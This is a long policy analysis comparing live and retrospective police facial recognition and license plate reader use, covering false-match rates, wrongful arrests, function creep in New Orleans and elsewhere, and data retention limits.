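| Use | Faces checked | Faces compared with each | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
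|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live cameras on a busy day | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| One retrospective search | 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 10,000 retrospective searches | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 |

This calculation does not depend on timing. A day of live scanning produces far more false matches than one retrospective search because it checks 100,000 people, but a police force that runs thousands of retrospective searches a year can easily produce more.

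Police can raise the threshold to get fewer false matches, but they then miss more of the people they are looking for. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, the national retrospective system lists the most similar images from more than 16.5 million facial records. If the person in the footage isn't in the database, every image listed shows someone else.

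The average number of false matches per search doesn't depend on whether the comparisons are independent, but the chance of getting at least one does. If the comparisons are independent, one search of a million faces has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false match. Real errors cluster, partly because relatives look alike. In February 2024, a live system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, to a picture of his brother, according to the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

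Error rates also vary between racial groups. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that British police use on the Police National Database. At one setting, searches for faces with no true match in the test data returned a false match 0.04 percent of the time for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. Police leaders are confident that training and manual checks protect the public from this bias, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem earlier.

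### Wrongful arrests in the United States

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The Washington Post had identified eight by January 2025, and lawsuits by three more people made news in 2026. All eleven cases began with a stored image, usually a still from security video.

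Police in several of these cases had plenty of time to check the match. Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop in October 2018, so they had more than a year to find out where he had been on the day of the theft. They held him for about 30 hours.

US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, and she was jailed for six months because of a mistaken facial recognition match, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. McConvey (2026) writes in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that her complaint alleges North Dakota police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating evidence.

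A match can also make police discount evidence that should have cleared the suspect. When officers accused a Florida man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's, he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News reports that the match was the main evidence police used against his alibi. Police had time to investigate the alibi, which defenders of retrospective identification consider an advantage of the method, but they believed the software instead.

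In Kentucky, prosecutors dropped fraud charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when somebody presented the check. He alleges in his complaint that the police department's own policy was to treat matches only as leads. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let his suit against the detective proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The same principle would apply to a live alert, because it concerns what police must do between a match and an arrest, however long they have.

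These cases can't show that a retrospective match is more dangerous than a live one, because American police routinely search stored images but rarely scan crowds, which leaves few chances for live errors. The best-known exception is New Orleans, where the Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had received live alerts from a private camera network. Retrospective errors are probably undercounted too, because the known cases mostly involve people who learned that software had picked them out and then found a lawyer or a journalist.

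The cases show that extra time is a weak safeguard. A retrospective error can also be harder to undo than a live one. Someone whom police stop in the street by mistake may be able to prove their identity within minutes, whereas Lipps had to contest from jail a case that detectives in another state had already built against her.

### Live and retrospective use in Britain

British police use both live and retrospective identification heavily, which makes Britain a better place to compare them. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition by March 2026, according to POST. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) describes a consultancy's count of 613 live deployments by police between 2015 and September 2025, 463 of them in 2024 and 2025.

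The most detailed live figures come from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and appear in its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and in BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The retrospective figures come from CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which summarizes an inspection by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate.

| | Live: the Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Retrospective: UK police, year to March 2026 |
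|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 3 million faces scanned | 291,341 searches |
| Compared with | A watchlist for each operation | Mainly the Police National Database |
| Matches | 10 false alerts | At least one possible match in 74% of searches |
| Arrests | 962 | No comparable count |
| Result of errors | Six people questioned briefly, none arrested | Police do not always keep records |

The Met did not stop the other four people the system wrongly flagged, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. The Metropolitan Police's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts for the previous year, again from more than three million faces, and more than 2,100 arrests in total.

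These live error rates are very low. If the Met's watchlists held 10,000 faces on average, three million passers-by meant about 30 billion comparisons, and the ten false alerts amount to a false match rate of one in three billion. If retrospective searches were equally accurate and each covered all 16.5 million records, the 291,341 searches would involve 4.8 trillion comparisons and produce about 1,600 false matches, 160 times as many as the live cameras. The true number is probably higher, because security footage is often of lower quality than images from cameras police set up for facial recognition.

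Most false matches in a retrospective search harm nobody, because an operator rejects them. But HMICFRS found that officers had sometimes relied on a possible match without enough further checks. It also found that records were missing and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Without a record of why someone became a suspect, neither the suspect nor an inspector can trace the mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that audits by the data protection regulator found better compliance in live use than in retrospective use.

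Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance isn't statistically significant. That depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5 percent of the time. If 40 percent were, the chance would be about 1 percent. Black people make up roughly 14 percent of London's population, so the Met's claim holds only if a much larger share of the people passing the cameras were Black, or if the watchlists explain the imbalance.

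A live error in London has also led to something worse than a brief conversation. Officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give his fingerprints. He said the experience left him distressed and afraid that it would happen again.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy on live use and lost on April 21, 2026. They argued that it left officers too much freedom to decide where to scan and for whom. The judges disagreed, because the policy allows live use only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorize deployments.

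The ruling is poor evidence about harm because the claimants did not argue that live use was disproportionate. The judges refused to admit expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of live use because they considered them irrelevant to whether the policy was clear enough. Page says the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered (*The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, 2026). The claimants planned to appeal (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, 2026), and the Home Office has since announced a statutory framework.

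A newer pilot combines the riskier features of live and retrospective use. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026) reports that the Met is letting 100 officers use their phones to photograph suspects without consent and compare the photographs with a million custody images. Officers have as little time as with a live alert, and the comparison set is far larger than a typical watchlist. At a false match rate of one in a million, every photograph would produce one false match on average, so the pilot's safety depends heavily on a much stricter threshold.

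### *Glukhin* and the punishment of a protester

A correct match can do more harm than a false one if the police are looking for someone who has done nothing wrong. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram. A week later they arrested him in the metro, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his demonstration.

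Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that they had used it, partly because the government never clearly denied it and offered no other explanation of how police had identified him so quickly. If courts required direct proof, they would almost never hear cases about secret use, whether live or retrospective.

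The judges found that identifying Glukhin from the Telegram pictures was unnecessary in a democratic society, because his protest had endangered nobody. They considered the live search for him even harder to justify.

The facts suggest that the retrospective search did more harm than the live one. The retrospective search identified an unknown man from a picture and made him a suspect. Once police had his name, they could probably have found him at home. The live search made the arrest easier, but it didn't stop him from speaking, because the protest was already over. Live identification matters more when police want to break up a demonstration or detain people on their way to one.

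*AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study of China by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress later unrest. The study measured purchases, so it can't show whether protests declined because police could find people in a crowd or because they could identify them afterwards.

### Officers who search for people they know

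Plate reader databases let officers look up partners, former partners and strangers. In Sedgwick, Kansas, the police chief used Flock cameras to track his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend, searching for their vehicles 228 times in a little over four months in 2023. A police lieutenant in nearby Kechi used Flock's system to follow his estranged wife. Crow's Nest reported in November 2026 that four more officers had resigned or faced charges over misuse of plate reader data.

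Police misuse of databases is older than these cameras. A 2016 Associated Press investigation found that American police officers had been fired or suspended, or had resigned, more than 325 times in three years for misusing confidential databases. Officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbors and journalists, among others. The total covers many kinds of police database, so it doesn't show how much of the abuse involved location records.

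A stalker can use archived sightings to learn where somebody works, when they go home and whom they visit. A hotlist alert is more useful to an officer who wants to confront the person immediately. A ban on live alerts would prevent that use, but an officer could still learn a former partner's routine from the archive and wait where they are likely to be.

These incidents come to light only when someone complains or checks the search logs, so they can't be used to estimate how often misuse occurs. An officer who looks up a partner once and enters a plausible reason may never be noticed. The cases also involve private motives, whereas searches for new official purposes raise separate questions about whether limits last.

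### Evidence on chilling effects

In its case against retrospective identification, EDRi assumes that people fear being identified next month about as much as being identified now. The best-known studies of chilling effects don't test this directly.

The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, surveyed 1,092 Londoners about live facial recognition for a 2019 report. Among respondents aged 16 to 24, 38 percent said they would stay away from events where police used it. They might not actually do so, and the panel did not ask them about police searching the footage afterwards.

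Elizabeth Stoycheff ran an experiment on 255 people in 2016. She reminded some of them that the government might monitor what they did online, then showed participants a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they considered surveillance justified and thought others disagreed with them. Because Stoycheff assigned the reminder at random, the experiment is better evidence of cause than a survey, but it measured willingness to post online, which is a smaller commitment than joining a march.

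Jonathon Penney's 2016 study examined actual behavior by tracking traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance became public. Views dropped immediately, and the longer trend also turned downward. This was not a randomized experiment, so other events could have contributed. But Wikipedia readers had no reason to expect an officer to stop them on the spot, so if surveillance caused the drop, the prospect of later consequences was enough to deter them. This gives EDRi's argument some indirect support.

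None of the three studies compares live with retrospective surveillance. The Home Office survey that Gikay cites covered both, but it measured only what people would accept, which may differ from what would keep them at home. Researchers could compare the two directly by inviting people to similar public meetings, randomly telling some that cameras would identify them on arrival and others that police might search the footage later, and counting how many in each group came.

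Courts have had to rule without such evidence. In the London case, Carlo said that live cameras at demonstrations risked deterring people from lawful protest, but the judges excluded or gave no weight to large parts of her statement because they considered them an advocate's opinion. They accepted that live use could affect freedom of expression and assembly, but were satisfied because the policy requires officers to consider that risk before each deployment, although officers have little data to estimate it.

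### The benefits of each use

Live identification has a good record of finding people police already want. The Metropolitan Police says more than a quarter of its 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls. Police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the first 1,400 or so people they arrested through live deployments. In Croydon, south London, a trial using cameras on street furniture led to the arrest of a woman wanted for more than 20 years, according to IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial*.

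SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Croydon trial produced 173 arrests from more than 470,000 people who passed the cameras, or about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 and led to no arrests directly from facial recognition. The rail trial also produced one false match. The benefit therefore differed greatly between the two trials, although both scanned innocent people on a similar scale.

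The Met also says crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same months a year earlier. This comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of extra officers or a wider decline in crime. When Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* appeared, the Met had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the reported fall in crime or the report of only one false alert.

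Police can use retrospective searches to identify a suspect they don't yet know, which they can't do with a watchlist. *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (Biometric Update, 2025) reports that the inspectorate valued this enough to recommend that police check images against available databases before closing any investigation. But nobody has published a national count of the crimes these searches solve. In Britain, 74 percent of searches return a possible match, and an unknown number of those return only the wrong people.

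Scottish figures suggest the useful share may be far smaller. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025). Only about 2 percent of Scottish searches produced a match, and many custody photographs were too poor to use, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. Even at that rate, 291,341 searches would produce about 5,800 matches a year, six times the Met's annual arrests from live cameras. But a match is only a lead, and many leads never result in an arrest.

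The best statistical evidence for retrospective use comes from a study of 268 US cities between 1997 and 2020. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that homicide fell more in cities whose police adopted facial recognition. Since American police mostly search stored images, the result probably reflects retrospective use. But cities chose when to adopt the technology and may have changed their policing in other ways at the same time.

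Police count an arrest from live identification as soon as it happens and have good reason to publicize it. A retrospective match may contribute to a conviction a year later, alongside witnesses and phone records, and never be counted. The published numbers therefore probably understate what retrospective searches achieve, as well as understating their mistakes.

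## Whether limits on surveillance systems last

A time limit restrains police only while they follow it and legislators keep it in force. Many critics expect both groups to stop doing so, because officials with a surveillance system tend to find new uses for it, a pattern these critics call function creep.

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year use the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in a data-processing system's proper purpose. The system ends up doing something different in kind, but each step looks like a small extension of the last, so the public never has the debate that the change deserves. By this definition, an expansion that a parliament debates and votes on is hardly function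 creep, though critics often call it that.

An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that Koops and others treat function creep as an exception, and argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems. The Dutch public administration scholar Michiel de Vries (2011) similarly argued in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* that governments routinely use policy instruments for purposes nobody originally intended. If these arguments are right, legislators should judge a camera network by what it could do as well as what its buyers promise.

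A system can creep in three ways:

- It gets a new purpose, as when police use plate readers to check where a pupil lives.
- It gets new users, as when immigration officers search a town's cameras.
- Its mode changes, as when police with permission to search stored images start receiving live alerts, or when they store and search what a live system records.

A change of mode bears most directly on time limits, and it may require no new camera.

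### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020, after the police department admitted hiding its use of the technology from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group. An early draft of the law would also have required approval procedures and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that those requirements were removed before the council voted. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4 to 2 to relax the ban, according to Police Magazine (2022).

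The new ordinance in effect allowed only retrospective use. Under the procedure described in The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), police investigating a violent crime could send a still image of a suspect to a state center in Baton Rouge. The center returned a match only if two trained examiners agreed on it. Police had to report each search to the council and could not use facial recognition as a "surveillance tool". Investigators complained that the process was slow and often produced nothing. Police records show that it helped in just one case that led to an arrest after October 2022.

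From early 2023, officers also had a much faster option in Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former officer Bryan Lagarde. It fitted more than 200 cameras with live facial recognition, many of them outside bars and shops. When someone on its watchlist passed, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. Project NOLA claims that the cameras contributed to at least 34 arrests, but nobody can verify that number. The Post found that at least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council.

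One investigation in 2024 moved from stored images to live alerts. A detective looking for a man who had snatched a phone sent Lagarde stills from a city camera. Lagarde searched older video for the man's clothes, found a clearer picture of his face and ran facial recognition on it to get a possible name. The detective compared that name with photographs and tattoos on social media and obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde then put the man on the watchlist, and a few days later a camera recognized him in the French Quarter and alerted police. The detective checked the match more carefully than police did in many of the wrongful arrests, but the ordinance required state examiners for the face search and did not provide for live alerts.

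The Post began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025. In April, after a captain flagged the alerts in a review, police chief Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn them off until she was sure they were legal. That stopped the app, but Lagarde's staff still received the alerts and passed them on by phone, text and email. Lagarde was still sending police what he called "unsolicited" tips in December, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

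Police plainly solicited some of the contact. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails that a privacy researcher obtained, in which officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects. Officers also used the system to search past footage. After a robbery suspect was in custody, one officer asked for video of the suspect from before the robbery. The department dismissed the researcher's complaint, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley has no records from after November and acknowledges that he is inferring that the practice continues.

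Whether police broke the ordinance depends largely on that word. The city's top prosecutor compared an alert from Lagarde to a call from a resident who sees a crime from her window. The comparison fits alerts that police did not request, but not cases where an officer sends in a picture of someone's face and asks where that person is. Kirkpatrick herself concluded that the alerts probably violated the ordinance, according to Biometric Update.

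Attempts to legalize live facial recognition in New Orleans have stalled. A council member withdrew a proposed ordinance in August 2025 after several postponements (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). A draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022) would let police use the technology to locate people, for example with an arrest warrant or with a lieutenant's approval when investigating certain listed crimes. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) also reports that in September 2026 New Orleans became the latest city to refuse money from a $300 million federal program for high-tech policing.

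The written limit stayed in place, but some officers ignored it for two years. The council had restricted police use of facial recognition but had not anticipated that someone else would run it for them.

### What officers typed into Flock's search box

The best evidence of new purposes and new users comes from the search logs of Flock, the plate reader company. Officers must enter a reason for each search, often just a word or two. Because one search can cover thousands of agencies' cameras, each agency's log also records searches by other agencies. Activists could therefore request the logs of a single police department in Illinois and see what officers across the country had been looking for. The Barbed Wire (2025), a Texas news outlet, reviewed the same data independently.

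404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* used these logs to reveal in May 2025 that local police were running searches for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, which had no contract with Flock. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports more than 4,000 searches for federal immigration purposes. The ACLU notes that the logs also recorded a Texas officer's search for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff's office said it was worried about her safety, but records that emerged later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation.

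EFF, the digital rights group, then assembled a much larger set of logs, covering more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It looked for searches whose logged reasons mentioned protests and compared their dates with those of known demonstrations. Police in Tulsa ran at least 38 such searches. In Tempe, Arizona, officers searched 425 camera networks in connection with a "No Kings" protest, apparently for any red vehicle within a certain period.

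In a later analysis, EFF found that police also used the cameras for minor matters. School police in Buford, Georgia, where the school system has about 6,000 students, used more than half of their searches to check whether families lived in the district. Some of these searches covered more than 5,800 networks. Other agencies searched for job applicants, and 26 ran searches over noise complaints.

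| Subject | Searches found | Agencies | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | More than 4,000 | Local and state police in many places | Reported May 2025 |
| Protests | Hundreds | More than 50 | December 2024 to October 2025 |
| Romani people, often with slurs | Hundreds | More than 80 | June 2024 to October 2025 |
| School residency in Buford | More than 375 | 1 | January 2025 to March 2026 |

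The figures on Romani people come from EFF's review of 2025. In many of those searches, officers gave no suspected crime.

The logs prove that police run protest-related searches but give little evidence of how common they are. Even a thousand would be only one in 12,000 of the searches EFF examined, and the 50 agencies that ran them are about 1.3 percent of the agencies in the logs. Some officers had good reason to search, such as police in Wichita, Kansas, who ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to harm protesters. But about 20 percent of the reasons officers entered were vague words such as "investigation", which would be about 2.4 million of the 12 million searches. The logs don't show how many of those concerned protests or were personal searches like the stalking cases.

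Whether the searches were lawful depends on the state, and often on whether any limit existed. In Ridgeland, Mississippi, the police chief told the press that the cameras help solve cases ranging from "theft to crimes of violence". Officers later ran searches for reasons that included school residency, employment and music. This is a good example of function creep, but the chief's remark was not legally binding.

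A 2019 Washington State law forbids local police to give federal authorities non-public information for immigration enforcement, so some of the sharing there may have been illegal, as The Herald explains. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) found that at least eight police agencies had shared their license plate reader networks directly with the U.S. Border Patrol at some point that year. The report also found agencies whose networks the Border Patrol had reached without their explicit authorization. Almost all were open to "side door" searches, in which police in another state looked up plates for ICE.

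Officials at three police departments said they learned about the federal searches only when researchers called them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. At least three departments then changed their surveillance programs. Flock Safety replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that the researchers' study contained many errors and that they had not asked for Flock's data. Flock had already paused its federal pilot programs that summer, after police departments said they hadn't realized they were sharing access with border officers, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. A letter from Senator Ron Wyden, which 404 Media obtained, also names the Secret Service and the Navy's criminal investigators as federal users.

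All these searches went through stored records, so a ban on live identification would not have stopped any of them.

### Changes that governments announced

Governments have also expanded surveillance systems in public, usually with a law or ministerial decision to support the change.

| System | Original limit | Later change | How it became public | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore's Covid app | Ministers promised to use the data only for contact tracing | Police could demand the data for criminal investigations | A minister told parliament in January 2021 | Existing criminal procedure law |
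| Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database | Working out which country must handle an asylum claim | Police access from 2015; facial images and children as young as six from 2026 | Published proposals | EU regulations |
| London's congestion charge cameras | Enforcing a road charge, with police requesting data case by case | Live access to all the data for counterterrorism police from 2007 | Government announcement | Ministerial exemption from parts of data protection law |
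| Sweden's preventive phone surveillance | A few foreigners awaiting deportation over suspected terrorist links | Wider groups from 2007; stored phone records from 2012 | Published bills | Statutes |

In Singapore, the law had not changed when the minister spoke. Police had always had the power to demand the data, and the public had relied on a promise with no statute behind it. After an outcry, parliament restricted police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, and the government stopped running the program in 2023. The discovery therefore led to a legal limit that was stronger than the earlier law but weaker than the original promise.

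The expansion of Eurodac was public from the start. Techdirt's *Classic Function Creep As EU Police May Gain Access To Asylum Seekers* (2012) criticized the proposal for police access before legislators adopted it. Anyone could contest the change, so it doesn't fit Koops's definition well. But the debate came too late for asylum seekers who had already given their fingerprints, as they are required to do, and could not withdraw them when the rules changed.

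London's plate-reading cameras are the closest parallel to New Orleans. At first, police had to ask for records about particular vehicles. The government then let them watch the whole stream live, promising that they would use this access only for national security, but London's mayor later opened the cameras to police investigating ordinary crime. Britain's wider police network of plate readers has grown without a statute written specifically for it. The network now makes tens of millions of reads a day, and police can keep them for up to a year.

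*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, describes how a Swedish limit on surveillance lasted for decades before a new law loosened it. A 1970s law let the security service tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organizations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not, usually no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to Swedish citizens and refused. The limit lasted until 2007, when a new law let the security service use preventive surveillance more widely. The government cited the old law as a precedent, even though legislators had accepted it only as a narrow exception.

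A 2012 Swedish law treated stored phone records more leniently than live surveillance. Agencies could obtain a phone's past locations without any specific level of suspicion and could approve their own requests. Prosecutors took over approving requests only in 2019, after an EU court ruling.

Naarttijärvi separates function creep from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which the purpose stays roughly the same but the conditions weaken. The 2007 law required particular reasons to believe that a specific person would commit a serious crime. A review found that this was hard to prove, so in 2015 legislators lowered the standard to a significant risk. Time limits could be weakened in the same way. A legislature could keep a ban on live identification but add exceptions, or extend a retention period from 21 days to 60, without giving the system a new purpose.

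### How new uses arise

Cost explains much of why surveillance systems gain new uses. Once a city has paid for cameras, storage and staff, it can't get that money back, but an additional use may cost very little. Lagarde used an $87,000 bequest to buy a batch of face recognition cameras, which he connected to his existing network, control room and group of willing businesses. Officers in Buford needed only a few words and a click to check a family's movements.

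Stored data make it more tempting to relax limits on surveillance, because an archive may already contain the answer to a question nobody had thought of when the data were collected. A murder investigator who knows that an app recorded who was near the victim will want to see the records. Refusing access may be right, but it means leaving a crime unsolved to protect a general principle.

Sharing data weakens any one agency's limits. Flock encourages agencies to share widely, and most do. If a town shares its data with 300 agencies, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of running a search that the town forbids its own officers to run, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one will run it. The Post has reported a similar problem with facial recognition bans in Austin and San Francisco, where officers asked colleagues in neighboring towns to run the searches.

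Suppliers can also add functions to installed cameras, as Flock has done with search by description and plans to do with live video. Such an update can turn an archive of license plates into a live video system without a vote by the council, unless its contract or local law requires one.

Emergencies make surveillance more likely to expand, because they give officials a reason to ask for more and make refusal politically risky, but expansion is not inevitable. Kirkpatrick told the New Orleans council that the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street in January 2025 and a jail escape that May had shown the value of live alerts. An independent report on the attack recommended several new police tools, but facial recognition was not among them. Sweden's committee refused to widen surveillance after a prime minister's murder.

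### Systems that stopped or stayed within their limits

These cases all came to attention because something changed, so they can't show how often limits fail. Plenty of American examples suggest that limits can last. According to Stanley, Chicago and Detroit invested in live facial recognition but never turned it on after realizing how much opposition it would cause. Tampa deployed it in 2001, but officers stopped using it because police logs showed that it had not identified anyone from the police database. The Post reports that four states and at least 19 cities explicitly bar their police from live use. Some officers have evaded local bans on facial recognition, so the existence of a ban doesn't prove that police comply with it. Still, Stanley knows of no other American city with a program like the one in New Orleans.

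Some time limits have become stricter or more secure. Norfolk police now keep plate data for 21 days instead of 30, and New Hampshire legislators have cancelled the repeal of the state's three-minute limit.

Some cities have also given up whole systems. Tokson counts more than 80 that have canceled or declined to renew plate reader contracts. That is a substantial number, but 404 Media reports that Flock's cameras were in more than 5,000 communities by May 2025. Even if all 80 cities had been Flock customers, they would make up only about 1.6 percent of those communities. Sundberg (2025) reports that the university's study led several cities in Washington State to reconsider, and Techdirt reports that some American cities were covering their cameras with garbage bags by June 2026.

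A cancellation is weak evidence that limits last, because cities often cancel after finding that the limits have failed. But it does show that a city can abandon a system it has paid for. Baltimore also canceled the contract for its aerial program, in February 2021, four months before the full appeals court ruled against the program. In Birmingham, England, police took down more than 200 cameras in mainly Muslim neighborhoods after residents learned in 2010 that counterterrorism money had paid for them.

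Known cases can give a misleading picture of how often limits fail. Suppose 1,000 cities adopt plate readers with written limits, and police in 50 of them break the limits. Journalists expose 40 of those cities and write about only 10 of the other 950. The failure rate would be 80 percent among the cities covered but 5 percent among all 1,000. Known cases can also understate the failure rate, because violations committed in secret may never be discovered.

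To get a fair sample, researchers would have to select systems at approval, before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could take every city in several states that approved a certain kind of system within the same two years, record each city's original limits, and follow all the cities for the same length of time. They would need to check a random selection of searches against case files, since an officer can enter "investigation" as the reason for almost any search. They should count limits that became stricter as well as those that weakened, and record legislative votes to change limits separately from breaches by police. If the sample were large enough, they could also compare bans on live use with retention limits to see which last longer.

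Access to records would be the main obstacle. Several Washington agencies refused to release some or all of their Flock logs, arguing that the logs were not public records because the agencies had never looked at them. Project NOLA does not have to disclose its matches because it is a private organization. EFF's data come closest to a fair sample because they cover thousands of agencies that were not selected for misconduct. But EFF searched the data for telling words and did not compare each agency's searches with the limits that agency had adopted.

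## Limits on storage, access and purpose compared with limits on timing

A ban on live identification still lets police search stored records, and most known misuse of plate readers has involved such searches. Legislators can instead make police delete records sooner, get approval before searching, search only for listed reasons, log what they do or stop sharing data. At least four American states adopted such rules in 2026.

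### How much a retention limit removes

A retention limit works even if nobody checks an officer's motives. Once a record is deleted, neither a dishonest officer nor a future government can search it.

Washington State's 21-day limit took effect in March, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). Connecticut adopted the same limit, effective October 1, according to Chen's *Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (2026). Oregon chose 30 days, according to Hoodline's *Oregon Slaps New Limits on Plate Spies* (2026), while Arkansas lets state agencies keep plate data for up to 150 days, News From The States reports. The table shows how many sightings of one car would remain stored under each limit if cameras recorded it two to three times a day, as happened with the plaintiffs' cars in Norfolk.

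| Limit | Where it applies | Sightings of one car |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire | Almost always none |
| 7 days | Austin, Texas | 14 to 21 |
| 21 days | Virginia since July 2025; Washington and Connecticut since 2026 | 42 to 63 |
| 30 days | Oregon since 2026; Norfolk until July 2025 | 60 to 90 |
| 150 days | Arkansas state agencies | 300 to 450 |
| 12 months | Britain's national system | 730 to 1,095 |

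Virginia's cut in the retention period from 30 to 21 days removed about 30 percent of the sightings from the archive. If a driver passes a camera near a clinic every Tuesday, the archive now shows three visits instead of at least four. That does little to hide a current routine from an officer. But the limit stops officers from looking up last year's visits, which is the kind of search that critics of archives fear most.

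Automatic deletion also misses copies. In the Norfolk case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) notes that the retention period doesn't prevent police from keeping data they have downloaded. The Code of Virginia forbids downloads unrelated to a permitted purpose, but enforcing that requires someone to find the improper download. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* warns that unclear wording in the city's contract may let the vendor, Flock, keep some scan data beyond seven days and share it with outside police.

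### How old a useful record is

Police object that short storage limits stop them from solving some cases. The best way to test this would be to measure how old each record was when it helped solve a crime. The closest public figures come from the California State Auditor (2020), who examined the age of the images officers searched for during six months of 2019. The table leaves out Marin, one of the four agencies examined, which had only 26 searches.

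| Police agency | Retention period | Searches | For images up to 6 months old | For images over 1 year old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresno | 1 year | 850 | 92% | 2% |
| Sacramento | 2 years | 4,262 | 84% | 12% |
| Los Angeles | 5 years | 28,874 | 42% | 50% |

Fresno's officers searched for images older than any Fresno keeps, probably in the databases of agencies with longer retention limits. A city's retention limit therefore doesn't restrict its own officers if they can search another agency's older images.

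Los Angeles may have more long investigations, or its officers may simply search all the images available. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and they include searches that didn't help an investigation. They also can't help a legislator choose between 21 days and 60, because both fall within the first six months. None of the agencies considered how useful older images were when setting its limit, although each could have used its search logs to find out.

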